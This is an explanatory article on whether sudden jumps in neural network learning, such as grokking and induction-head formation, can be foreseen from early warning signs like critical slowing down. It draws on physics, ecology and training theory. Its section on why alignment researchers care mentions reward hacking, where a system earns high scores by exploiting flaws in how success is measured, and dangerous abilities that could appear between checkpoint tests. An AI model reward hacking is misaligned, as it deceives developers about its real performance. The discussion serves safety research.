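# Warning signs before sudden jumps in neural network learning

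## Sudden jumps in learning and what counts as a warning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does some task well. Progress tends to look gradual when averaged over everything a network learns, but single abilities can improve suddenly. A network may do no better than guessing at a task for most of its training and then, within a comparatively short stretch, learn to do it almost perfectly. Physicists and ecologists have found that some sudden changes in systems such as magnets, lakes and forests have advance signs. For instance, a lake that is losing its stability recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances (critical slowing down), and its fluctuations grow. Researchers want to know whether jumps in learning have comparable signs, and whether anyone could detect them early enough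 to act.

### The vocabulary of training

The loss is a number that measures how bad a network's outputs are on a set of examples, so lower is better. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Training lowers the loss in many small moves. At each training step the computer draws a batch of examples and works out the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss on that batch fastest. It then moves the weights the other way. In the simplest form the rule is

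w ← w − η(g + λw)

where w stands for the weights and g for the gradient on the batch. The learning rate η sets the length of the move. The term λw is weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. Because a batch is only a sample of the training data, g differs a little from the gradient over the whole set, and this random difference is the gradient noise. A run that uses all its training data at every step has no noise of this kind, which matters for any warning sign that relies on fluctuations.

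Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they can later measure things nobody thought to measure during the run. They also repeat runs with different seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its data. Because the runs are otherwise identical, the spread between them shows how much of a result is luck. Researchers also hold some examples back from training. Training accuracy is the share of right answers on the examples used for training, and test accuracy is the share on the examples held back. A network that only memorises has high training accuracy and low test accuracy. A plateau is a stretch in which the loss or the test score barely changes.

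### Two standard jumps

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with about 400,000 weights. The task was to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn the table's structure only from the half used for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. They ran this experiment without weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin; in their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed,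 compared with most alternatives. On a task about combining permutations, when 25 to 30 per cent of the table was available for training, reducing that share by one percentage point increased the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, later found the same pattern across five seeds on addition modulo 113. They used weight decay, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 steps.

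The other standard case comes from language models. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones in a transformer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. After a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", for example, a second "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. The induction head uses information from a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gain from context was below 0.15 nats early in training and roughly 0.4 nats later, and more than three quarters of the final gain formed between 2.5 and 5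 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models showed the jump in gain only when the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints per run for their large models, so the coincidence in time is weaker evidence there than in the small models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines a cleaner case, a synthetic labelling task. The network first settled into picking at random between the two labels in its context. The loss then dropped suddenly to near zero as the induction circuit formed.

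How sudden these jumps look depends partly on the scale used to measure them. In the division run, up to several hundred thousand steps lay between the first signs of generalisation and near-perfect accuracy. The rise looks steep because the usual plot has a logarithmic axis, on which the last 900,000 steps of a million-step run take up a sixth of the width. In the language models, the data seen so far doubles during the window, yet for the large models the window falls within the first one or two per cent of training. A steep curve is therefore a poor definition of a jump, and physics has a better one.

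### Continuous and abrupt transitions

Physicists describe a transition with a control parameter, whose change brings the transition about, and an order parameter, which is near zero before the transition and clearly non-zero after it. In iron, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is magnetisation. As the iron heats up, its magnetisation shrinks and reaches zero at a definite temperature, the Curie point. As the iron cools again, magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, so the transition is called continuous, or second-order.

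Freezing water is the standard example of an abrupt, or first-order, transition. Liquid water lacks the regular arrangement of molecules that ice has, and there is no series of half-ordered states between the two. The order parameter jumps from one value to another, and the water gives off a fixed amount of heat per kilogram as it freezes. Water can also stay liquid below its freezing point. It is then metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances even though ice would be more stable.

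In a network, test accuracy or the gain from context can serve as the order parameter, and the amount of data or the weight decay as the control parameter. An experimenter who heats a magnet slowly lets it settle at each temperature, but in a training run the weights keep moving while the settings usually stay much the same, so the number of steps may not be a control parameter at all. A continuous transition can also be very steep, so a steep plot of accuracy against steps does not by itself show that the transition was abrupt in the physicist's sense.

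The distinction between continuous and abrupt transitions leads to a simple claim that only continuous ones give advance warning. Near a continuous transition, the old state gradually loses stability, so the system recovers more slowly from disturbances and fluctuates more before the change. In an abrupt transition, another state takes over while the old one still withstands small disturbances, so monitoring the response to those disturbances gives no warning. *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a preprint that treats the degradation of self-training systems as a phase transition, states the claim without qualification. It says that first-order transitions have no signature of critical slowing down and that early warnings based on entropy (a measure of the diversity of outputs) cannot work for them.

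If the claim held, anyone worried about a jump would need to know only its kind. But the claim assumes that a network's jump belongs cleanly to one kind and that slowing is the only sign worth looking for. An ecologist sampling a lake may have little else to go on, but people with a network's checkpoints can read every weight, so they can look for other signs.

### Four tasks that pass for prediction

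People use "predicting" a jump to describe quite different achievements. They may mean recognising a jump afterwards, from the whole training curve and all the checkpoints, or detecting it while the ability is still forming. Forecasting during a plateau that a jump will come is harder, and forecasting when it will come, to within a stated number of steps, is harder still.

The United States Geological Survey (USGS) makes similar distinctions for earthquakes. Its *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* uses "early warning" only for a notification issued after an earthquake has started, which gives people seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking reaches them. Forecasts and probabilities state the chance of an earthquake within a given period. A prediction must specify the date and time, place and magnitude, and nobody has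 ever predicted a major earthquake by that standard. Early warning is still useful, and detecting a jump in learning after it has started could be too, if it left time to pause training before the network had fully learned the ability.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a quantity from it, and then compute that quantity for checkpoints saved earlier in training. The resulting curve may well begin to rise long before the test score does, but the researchers already know where the jump is and what it consists of, which makes their task much easier than spotting a warning during a live run.

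A precursor is a measurable change that comes before a jump in ability and depends on the process that produces the jump. The step counter goes up before every jump, and the overall size of the weights may too, but neither is a warning if it would have changed in the same way without the jump. A progress measure is computed from a model and improves gradually before the ability shows in the model's test score. Nanda and colleagues also require that such a measure precede the jump and have a causal link to it, and in grokking they found measures that improve during the apparent plateau. A progress measure can serve as a warning only if someone can compute it without first seeing the finished mechanism.

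An alarm's lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the jump it predicts. A false alarm is one raised in a run where the ability never appears. Earthquakes show how a warning sign can both raise false alarms and miss real events. USGS's *PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert* (2018) describes a forecast in China, decades ago, based on small tremors and unusual animal behaviour. Many people slept outdoors and survived the earthquake that followed. But such tremors rarely precede a large earthquake, and most earthquakes have no precursors. The next large earthquake in China had none, and thousands died.

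Counting false alarms requires runs in which no jump occurs, so they cannot be measured from successful runs alone. Runs without a jump are easy to find. In Power and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table as training data. One-layer language models would work equally well, because they never form induction heads. Reports of such runs need to state the number of training steps, since a jump might come later. Most of the grokking experiments stopped at 100,000 steps, when the famous division run would still have counted as a failure.

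### Jumps over training and jumps across scale

So far we have discussed jumps over training time, within one run. The word "jump" also covers changes across models of increasing size, where a small model fails at a task, a larger one fails too, and a still larger one succeeds. Barez and colleagues report sharp changes of both kinds, although some of those across scale come from the choice of metric. Within a run, each state of the network develops from the previous one, and a researcher can save checkpoints as often as storage allows, or disturb the weights and watch them recover. A model with one billion weights and a model with ten billion come from separate runs, with no such path between them. Slow recovery in the smaller model might be a sign that it is about to jump, but it is not a sign of the larger model's jump in the same way.

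### Why alignment researchers care

Much of the interest in these jumps comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, often at intermediate checkpoints. Barez and colleagues argue that if an ability can appear with a little more training or a slightly larger model, a checkpoint test that finds no dangerous abilities offers limited assurance about the final model. Olsson and colleagues raise the same worry about undesired behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which increasing the number of weights by as little as 30 per cent led to reward hacking.

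Not every dangerous ability has to appear abruptly. One may build up over months of training, while ordinary tests can detect it. Researchers who study transitions for safety reasons tend to accept this. They argue for starting with jumps because testers have a chance to notice a danger that develops gradually, but may not get one if it appears suddenly.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases a safety plan on the assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to computation, research effort and data. The evidence offered is that large discontinuous jumps are rare in the history of technology, and that ordinary scaling has so far tended not to produce them on sufficiently broad benchmarks. Under this assumption, progress could still be very fast in calendar time if the inputs also grow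 quickly, and foresight would still be necessary.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Barez and colleagues describe a model in which a network learns many separate skills, each perhaps abruptly, while the total loss falls smoothly because some skills are needed more often in the data than others. A broad benchmark also averages over many skills, so general capability could improve almost continuously while a single skill, possibly a dangerous one, still appeared suddenly.

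## Continuous transitions: why slowing and larger fluctuations come first

A continuous transition gives warning because the old state loses its stability gradually. Physicists usually show this with a model that has a single variable, the order parameter m, and they treat its value as the position of a ball in a valley. The height of the valley at each point is

F(m) = a m²/2 + b m⁴/4

where b is a fixed positive number and a is the control parameter. For a magnet, m is the magnetisation, and a grows with the distance of the temperature above the Curie point.

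### A valley that flattens

The ball rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope, as if through thick syrup, so it never overshoots:

dm/dt = −a m − b m³

While a is positive, the valley has one lowest point, at m = 0. If something pushes the ball a short way from there, the m³ term is too small to matter, and the displacement shrinks in proportion to exp(−at). The recovery time is 1/a, after which about 37 per cent of the displacement remains. As a falls towards zero, the valley flattens and the recovery time grows without limit. At a = 0, only the m³ term pulls the ball back, and the displacement eventually shrinks as one over the square root of time, which is slower than any exponential decay.

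Once a is negative, m = 0 is the top of a small hill between two new valleys, whose lowest points lie at m = ±√(−a/b). These points move apart smoothly from zero as a falls further, so m grows without a jump. Because a determines both the recovery time and when m leaves zero, recovery always slows before a transition of this kind if a changes slowly enough.

Byrd, Erez and colleagues (2019) showed in *Biochemical feedback and its application to immune cells II* that the 1/a law holds not only for magnets but also for a class of models of chemical feedback inside cells. They then gave immune cells different doses of a drug and measured how long the level of a signalling protein took to settle. Doses that left the cells nearer their critical point produced slower responses, as the theory predicts. Because they had used the theory to estimate how near the cells were to that point, they repeated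 the comparison using the entropy of the measured protein levels, which does not depend on the theory, and found the same pattern.

### What constant noise does

Most systems receive a steady stream of small disturbances, so an observer can learn how they recover without pushing them. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature k, the standard description is

dx = −kx dt + s dW

where x is the distance from the lowest point, −kx is the pull back towards it, and s dW is a random kick with variance s² dt. The curvature k corresponds to a in the valley above. During a short time dt, the pull removes a fraction 2k dt of the variance of x and the kicks add s² dt. Gain and loss balance when the variance is s²/(2k).

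The lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between x now and x one time unit later. It equals exp(−k), because the pull shrinks any displacement by that factor in one time unit and the new kicks have no connection with the old displacement. With s² = 0.02, the formulas give:

| Curvature k | Recovery time 1/k | Variance s²/(2k) | Lag-one autocorrelation exp(−k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
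| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

The kicks are equally strong in every row. The variance grows a hundredfold only because the effect of each kick takes longer to fade, so the effects of more kicks add together.

These figures hold for a perfectly parabolic valley. In F(m), the m⁴ term confines the ball once it strays far enough. With b = 1 and the same noise, the variance at a = 0 is only about 0.07, roughly seven times its value at a = 1. The variance still rises, but the size of the rise depends on the valley's shape farther from the bottom, which an observer rarely knows.

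Unlike the autocorrelation, the variance also depends on s. If s² doubles and the valley stays the same, the variance doubles too, and anyone watching only the variance will raise a false alarm. In their review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) warn that many ecological records probably have this problem because the weather is becoming more variable. Autocorrelation can mislead too, because measurement error adds uncorrelated scatter, which pushes the measured autocorrelation below its true value.

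### How ecologists and climate scientists estimate the signs

Scheffer and colleagues made the case for general warning signs in a 2009 review in *Nature*, which Dakos (2011), a coauthor, adapted for his thesis *Expecting the Unexpected*. Many of their examples are jumps between separate valleys, such as a clear lake turning turbid, and slowing can precede those too if the old valley flattens before it disappears. They list slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance as warning signs. They also report that slowing typically starts far from the threshold in models, which makes it attractive as a warning.

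The usual procedure has changed little since Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated data in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (2012). They simulated a plant population under grazing and raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps. The population collapsed at about step 970. They kept only the data from before the collapse and subtracted a smoothed version of the curve, because otherwise the population's slow decline would count as variance and as memory. If the smoothed curve follows the data too closely, however, subtracting it also removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

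They then computed the autocorrelation and the variance in a rolling window of 485 steps (half the series) that moves forward one step at a time. They tested for a rise with Kendall's τ, which is the share of window pairs in which the later window has the higher value, minus the share in which it has the lower value. It is +1 for a series that always rises and near zero for one with no trend. For the autocorrelation, τ was 0.94.

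A value that high could still be due to chance, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, which makes the indicator drift smoothly. A series of 970 steps contains only two non-overlapping windows of 485. Dakos and colleagues therefore fitted a simple statistical model with constant properties to the detrended data, generated 1,000 artificial series from it, and checked how often the indicator showed an equally strong trend in these series. The result also depends on the window length and the amount of smoothing, so they repeated the analysis for many combinations. Their example cannot show how the method performs in real time, because they knew where the collapse was and ended the data there.

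Evidence from real systems is mixed. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found rising autocorrelation before eight ancient climate shifts. The 2009 review also cites controlled experiments with lasers and neurons that showed slowing. It reports a rise in the variance of brain recordings minutes before epileptic seizures, but a later study found no evidence of slowing before seizures in humans. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports a negative result for bird populations.

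Even the direction of the change is uncertain in some systems. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe an ecological model in which the valley becomes narrower and steeper as the threshold approaches. The population then recovers faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall. An observer who tests only for a rise would miss this. The formulas above apply to a valley that flattens, but researchers still need to show that the valley flattens in the system they are studying.

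### Slow systems and fast-changing control parameters

A slow system needs longer windows because its successive values are nearly the same, so each new one adds little information. For estimating the variance of the process in the table, 500 observations taken one time unit apart are equivalent to about 380 independent ones when k = 1, about 50 when k = 0.1, and only 5 when k = 0.01. With 5 independent observations, the typical error of the estimate is around 60 per cent. The estimate is therefore least reliable close to the transition, where the signal should be strongest.

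Longer windows help only if the valley keeps its shape throughout the window. When the control parameter changes, a long window averages over states with different recovery times and blurs the rise. Ecologists therefore require the control parameter to change much more slowly than the system recovers, a condition called separation of timescales.

Changing the control parameter quickly also weakens the warning signs, and no choice of window can fix this. Suppose a falls at a constant rate r. The time left until a reaches zero is a/r, and the recovery time is 1/a. The system can adjust to the changing valley only while the time left exceeds the recovery time, so it stops keeping up at about a = √r. After that, its fluctuations don't have time to grow to the size the formula gives. If r is 0.0001 per time unit, the system keeps up until a is about 0.01, with 100 time units left, and most of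 the rise in the table has time to develop. If r is 0.01, it falls behind at a = 0.1, with 10 time units left, and never reaches the values in the last row of the table. Physicists call this lag the Kibble–Zurek mechanism, and Byrd and colleagues found the same square-root law in simulations of their cell model.

Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested how the rate at which heating increases affects warning signs, using a heated wire mesh in a metre-long air duct. Above a certain heating power, the air in the duct breaks into loud oscillations. When they raised the power in small steps and let the system settle each time, the oscillations began at about 600 watts. When they raised the voltage continuously at 120 millivolts per second, the oscillations began at a power about 470 watts higher. Despite this delay, faster ramps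 left less time between the alarm and the oscillations, and very fast ramps might leave too little time for anyone to act. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations, but variance rose almost at their onset, so the two signs can differ considerably in timing even though the simple theory predicts that they rise together.

### From valleys to gradient descent

The same calculation works for a network's weights if the loss near a minimum has the shape of a parabola. Take one direction in the space of weights, measure w from the minimum, and let the loss above the minimum be hw²/2, where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw plus gradient noise. Assume that the noise has a constant standard deviation s and is independent from step to step. One step of stochastic gradient descent, the training rule with randomly drawn batches, is then

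w ← (1 − ηh)w − η × noise

where η is the learning rate. Weight decay needs no separate term, because a decay of λ just adds λ to the curvature.

Each step multiplies the old displacement by 1 − ηh, so this factor is the lag-one autocorrelation. When ηh is small, recovery takes about 1/(ηh) steps. If V is the variance of w once it has settled, a step must leave it unchanged:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

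which gives

V = ηs²/(h(2 − ηh))

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derived the general form of this result for many weights in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The result holds only while η is below 2/h, because above that each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so the weight diverges. Earlier theories, which treated training as continuous in time, gave ηs²/(2h). The two formulas agree closely for directions that are losing their curvature but differ greatly for very sharply curved ones.

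As h falls, V grows roughly as 1/h, just as in the physical case. The mean excess loss, meaning the average loss above the minimum, behaves differently. It is hV/2, or

ηs²/(2(2 − ηh))

which tends to the constant ηs²/4 as h goes to zero. With η = 0.1 and s² = 1 the numbers are:

| Curvature h | Steps to recover, about 1/(ηh) | Weight variance V | Mean excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.053 | 0.0263 |
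| 0.1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.0251 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.0250 |

The weight variance grows almost a hundredfold, but the valley becomes shallower by nearly the same factor, and the mean excess loss drops by 5 per cent. For normally distributed noise, the standard deviation of the excess loss is √2 times its mean, so the swings in the loss become slower but not larger.

A real network has many directions, and the total loss adds up the contributions of all of them. The softening direction still contributes about as much as it always did, so swings in the total loss would not grow, even in this idealised case where the theory of slowing applies perfectly. The warning sign is larger fluctuations in the weights along the softening direction, which an observer must first find.

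Even there, variance alone can't distinguish a shallow direction from a steep one, because the weight also fluctuates widely when the curvature h is near the limit of 2/η. With η = 0.1, the weight variance is exactly the same at h = 1 and h = 19. The autocorrelation differs. It is 0.9 at h = 1 and −0.9 at h = 19, where the weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other at nearly every step.

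### Two meanings of a flattening loss

When people who train networks say the loss has flattened, they mean that the loss curve, the plot of loss against training steps, has become level. In the theory of slowing, flatness means low curvature of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the weights. Either kind of flatness can occur without the other.

Establishing critical slowing down requires measuring the recovery time or the curvature itself, because a plateau in the loss curve is not evidence of it. A network that has settled at the bottom of a steep, narrow valley has a level loss curve, but it recovers from a disturbance within a few steps and shows no sign of an approaching transition. The curve can also be level because the weights are passing close to a saddle point. There, training slows because the gradient is small, even if no minimum is losing its stability. The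 loss can also fall steadily when there is almost no curvature along the network's path, as on a long, even slope.

### Where the analogy breaks

The derivation assumed constant gradient noise, but real gradient noise varies with the position of the weights and the shape of the valley. Liu and colleagues also consider a common approximation, which they call somewhat crude, in which the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, s² = ch for some constant c. This changes the conclusion. The weight variance becomes cη/(2 − ηh), which hardly depends on h when ηh is small. The noise now weakens along with the pull, so the fluctuations no longer grow as the valley flattens, and the mean excess loss falls towards zero. The autocorrelation is still 1 − ηh, so the slowing remains visible.

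Measurements in trained networks depart even further from the simple theory. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) reports smaller weight fluctuations in flatter directions. This may be partly because most training runs use each example once per pass through the training set. An example's push on the weights then cannot recur until the next pass, and the noise in successive updates partly cancels. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) examines how this affects weight variance in flat directions. The effect should matter most in directions where recovery takes longer than a pass, which are also the directions where critical slowing down would appear.

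The noise also vanishes if a network fits every training example exactly, because the gradient on each example is then zero. The weights stop fluctuating as a result, however flat the valley is. This matters for the long plateau in grokking, when the network already fits its training data.

Changing the learning rate η during a run can imitate or hide the warning signs. If the curvature stays at 1 and η drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the autocorrelation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, as if a transition were coming, although the valley has not changed. The weight variance falls about tenfold, enough to cancel the rise that a tenfold loss of curvature would cause. Computing (1 − autocorrelation)/η, which equals the curvature h in the simple model, corrects the autocorrelation for changes in η. Changes in batch size also need a correction, because larger batches reduce the noise.

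The formulas also assume that the weights have had time to settle, which training may never allow. Starting from a fixed point, the variance after t steps is about η²s²t while t is much smaller than 1/(ηh), so it doesn't yet depend on h. For the first few hundred steps, the weights spread at nearly the same rate along a direction that needs 10,000 steps to recover as along one that needs 100,000, and the fluctuations can't be used to tell which direction is closer to instability.

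In the grazing example, the experimenters chose how fast to raise the control parameter. In a training run with constant settings, the curvature along one direction can change only when the other weights move, and the same training rule moves all of them. The curvature may therefore not change slowly compared with the recovery time, so researchers would have to check whether it does in each case.

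Deliberate disturbances avoid some of these problems. When Dakos compared warning signs in three models of desertification, only a longer recovery after a disturbance worked in all three. Ecologists can seldom run such tests on a whole lake or forest, but a researcher training a network can copy a checkpoint, shift the weights of one copy slightly along a chosen direction, and train both copies on the same batches. In the simple model, both copies have the same noise, so it cancels, and the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − ηh at each step. The researcher still has to choose a direction, and along a very soft one the gap takes many steps to shrink noticeably.

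## Abrupt transitions: when a jump gives no warning

At a continuous transition, the old valley flattens before the system leaves it. Before an abrupt transition, a second valley already exists, and the system can cross into it while the first is still steep. Whether it does depends largely on the noise, so an abrupt transition can come after no slowing or a great deal of it.

### A model with two valleys

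The simplest model of an abrupt transition makes the m⁴ term of the earlier landscape negative and adds an m⁶ term:

F(m) = a m²/2 − b m⁴/4 + c m⁶/6

Here b and c are fixed positive numbers, and a is again the control parameter. The ball still rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope, and the valley at m = 0 still has curvature a. Farther out, the m⁴ term bends the landscape down, and then the m⁶ term bends it back up. For some values of a, this creates a hill with a new valley beyond it. The landscape is symmetric, so the same happens at negative m.

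The ground is level where the slope is zero:

m(a − b m² + c m⁴) = 0

Apart from m = 0, this equation has solutions only if a is no greater than b²/(4c). Above that value, the old valley is the only one. As a falls, the new valley deepens, and the two states are equally good when both valleys reach the same depth. F is zero at the bottom of the old valley, so it must also be zero at the bottom of the new one:

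a/2 − b m²/4 + c m⁴/6 = 0

Solving the two equations together gives m² = 3b/(4c) and

a = 3b²/(16c)

The old valley's curvature is a, which is still positive here, so the old state still withstands small disturbances. The old valley disappears only at a = 0. With b = c = 1, the main stages are:

| a | State of the landscape | Height of the hill above the old valley | Recovery time in the old valley, 1/a |
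|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | New valley about to form at m = 0.71 | 0.021 | 4 |
| 0.1875 | Both valleys equally deep | 0.010 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | New valley deeper | 0.0027 | 10 |
| 0.01 | New valley much deeper | 0.000025 | 100 |
| 0 | Old valley gone | 0 | unlimited |

Between a = 0.1875 and a = 0, the old state is metastable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. Physicists call the state's limit of stability, a = 0, the spinodal.

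If there is almost no noise and the parameter a falls slowly, the ball stays near m = 0 until the old valley disappears, then rolls to m = 1. The order parameter jumps, so the transition is abrupt, yet the recovery time grows without limit beforehand, just as it does before a continuous transition. Close to m = 0, the m⁴ and m⁶ terms are negligible, so small disturbances fade in the same way in both models. An observer who measures only this recovery can tell that the old state is losing stability, but not whether the transition will be continuous or abrupt.

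This contradicts the claim that abrupt transitions never show slowing. The claim fails even in the model behind *Entropy Collapse*, which describes a system that repeatedly trains on its own outputs. Each round multiplies a small departure from the diverse state by (1 − β)α, where α is the strength of the feedback and β is the share of fresh data. The diverse state becomes unstable when this factor reaches 1, which happens at α = 1.003 if β = 0.003. For the same β, the factor implies a recovery time of about 9 rounds at α = 0.9, 77 at α = 0.99 and 330 at α = 1. The preprint correctly states that the recovery time is finite below the threshold, but this time grows without limit as α approaches the threshold, which is critical slowing down.

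### How noise carries a system over the hill

With noise, the ball need not wait for the old valley to disappear. A run of kicks in the same direction can carry it over the hill. If ΔF is the height of the hill above the old valley and D is the strength of the noise (half of s² in the earlier formulas), the average wait is proportional to

exp(ΔF/D)

provided that the hill is several times higher than D.

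At a = 0.1875, with b = c = 1, the top of the hill is at m = 0.5 and its height is 1/96. For D = 0.001, the exponent is about 10.4. Doubling the noise to 0.002 halves the exponent to 5.2, which shortens the wait by a factor of exp(5.2), or about 180. The full formula, which the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940, also includes the curvatures of the valley and the hilltop. It gives average waits of about 480,000 time units at D = 0.001 and 2,700 at D = 0.002. The recovery time is 5.3 time units in both cases. If a stays constant, the recovery time doesn't change before the jump, so there is no slowing to detect.

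If a falls slowly, noise determines how far the old valley flattens before the ball leaves. A rough guide is the value of a at which the hill is only five times as high as D:

| Noise D | Value of a at that point | Recovery time 1/a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.044 | 23 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0045 | 220 |

The factor of five is only a convenient marker, because if a falls more slowly, the noise has more time to cause a jump, which is then likely to come earlier. But an observer who starts measuring at a = 0.25, where recovery takes 4 time units, would see the recovery time lengthen by about a third in the noisiest system and more than fiftyfold in the quietest. The landscape is the same in every row, so we can't tell from a transition's abruptness alone whether slowing will precede it.

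### Why the moment of the jump is random

Most attempts to cross the hill fail. The ball climbs part of the way, rolls back, and within a few recovery times the attempt no longer affects its motion. The chance of crossing in the next time unit is therefore the same however long the ball has already waited. Waiting times with this property follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. With the average wait of 2,700 time units, one system in ten jumps within about 280 time units, and one in ten is still in the old valley after 6,100. Two systems with identical settings can thus jump at very different times, and nothing in the state of the valley distinguishes them beforehand.

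The crossing is fast. The ecologists Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, explain that the wait for a large excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. A successful climb takes about as long as the roll back down would. An observer who samples often enough may see the ball climbing, but the warning lasts no longer than an ordinary fluctuation.

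Someone who knew the height of the hill and the strength of the noise could still calculate the probability of a jump within a given period, which seismologists would call a forecast. Even this is difficult, because the exponential magnifies errors. At D = 0.001, overestimating the hill's height by 10 per cent makes the calculated wait nearly three times too long.

The noise is worth monitoring for the same reason. Stronger noise raises the variance without making a jump more likely in a system with only one valley, but it increases the risk of a jump by a large factor if there is a second valley. People who train networks control part of the noise through the learning rate and the batch size, so they can know in advance when it will change.

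### Hysteresis

In the quiet system, the ball moved to m = 1 when a reached zero. Raising a slightly above zero doesn't bring it back. The ball stays in the new valley until that valley vanishes at a = 0.25, and then it drops from m = 0.71 to m = 0. For a between 0 and 0.25, the state depends on the system's history, which is called hysteresis. Noise narrows this range because it lets the ball cross the hill early in both directions.

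Experimenters can test whether a transition is abrupt by sweeping the control parameter down and up again and checking for hysteresis, meaning that the system jumps at different values in each direction. The sweep has to be slow because a system near a continuous transition also lags behind a changing parameter. This lag produces a similar loop, but the loop shrinks as the sweep slows. *Entropy Collapse* reports hysteresis in a two-layer transformer trained on its own outputs. Close to the threshold, both the diverse and the collapsed state persisted, and their entropies differed by 2.9 nats.

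The return journey also shows that slowing can come late. On the way down, at a = 0.01, the ball is 0.01 from its limit of stability and recovers in 100 time units. On the way up, at a = 0.24, it is just as far from the other limit but recovers in about 4. The new valley vanishes by merging with the hill, and its curvature shrinks only as the square root of the remaining distance, so the valley stays fairly steep until close to the end. This is a saddle-node or fold bifurcation, the usual model for the collapse of lakes and fisheries. Recovery still slows without limit, but most of the slowing may happen in a period too short to measure.

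### A new state that starts small

The ball stands for the whole system, as if every part changed at once. In a large body of water that would be almost impossible, because the energy needed to turn all of it halfway into ice grows with its volume. Freezing starts instead with a small cluster of ice, called a nucleus. Its surface costs energy and its interior releases energy, so the total for a spherical nucleus of radius r is

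4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g

where γ is the cost per unit of surface and g the gain per unit of volume. The total rises until r = 2γ/g and falls after that. A nucleus below this critical radius tends to melt, and a larger one tends to grow until all the water has frozen. The barrier is 16πγ³/(3g²), so doubling the gain, for instance by cooling the water further, reduces the barrier to a quarter. Impurities and container walls lower it as well, which is why tap water rarely stays liquid far below its freezing point.

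Detecting a nucleus counts as a warning only if the nucleus is large enough. Nuclei below the critical radius form and melt all the time in water that may stay liquid for days, so an alarm for each of them would nearly always be false. A nucleus above that radius meets the definition of a precursor, because it comes before any change in the bulk of the water and is part of the process that produces that change. As an alarm, it resembles early warning of earthquakes, and the lead time is how long the nucleus takes to spread.

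An average over the whole system would miss the nucleus. A nucleus one per cent as wide as its container fills roughly a millionth of the volume and shifts the average by about the same fraction. To detect it, an observer has to look in the right place or examine every part separately. A partly formed circuit in a network could be similarly easy to miss, since it might involve few weights and barely affect the total loss. Whether such circuits have a critical size, below which training tends to undo them, is a separate question.

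### Sudden warmings in the Greenland ice

The best-studied natural test of these ideas concerns the Dansgaard–Oeschger events of the last ice age, when Greenland repeatedly warmed by 5 to 16.5 °C within a few decades. Oxygen isotopes in ice cores record the local temperature. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) used such a record to investigate whether the old climate state had lost its stability before each warming or whether noise had pushed the climate out of it.

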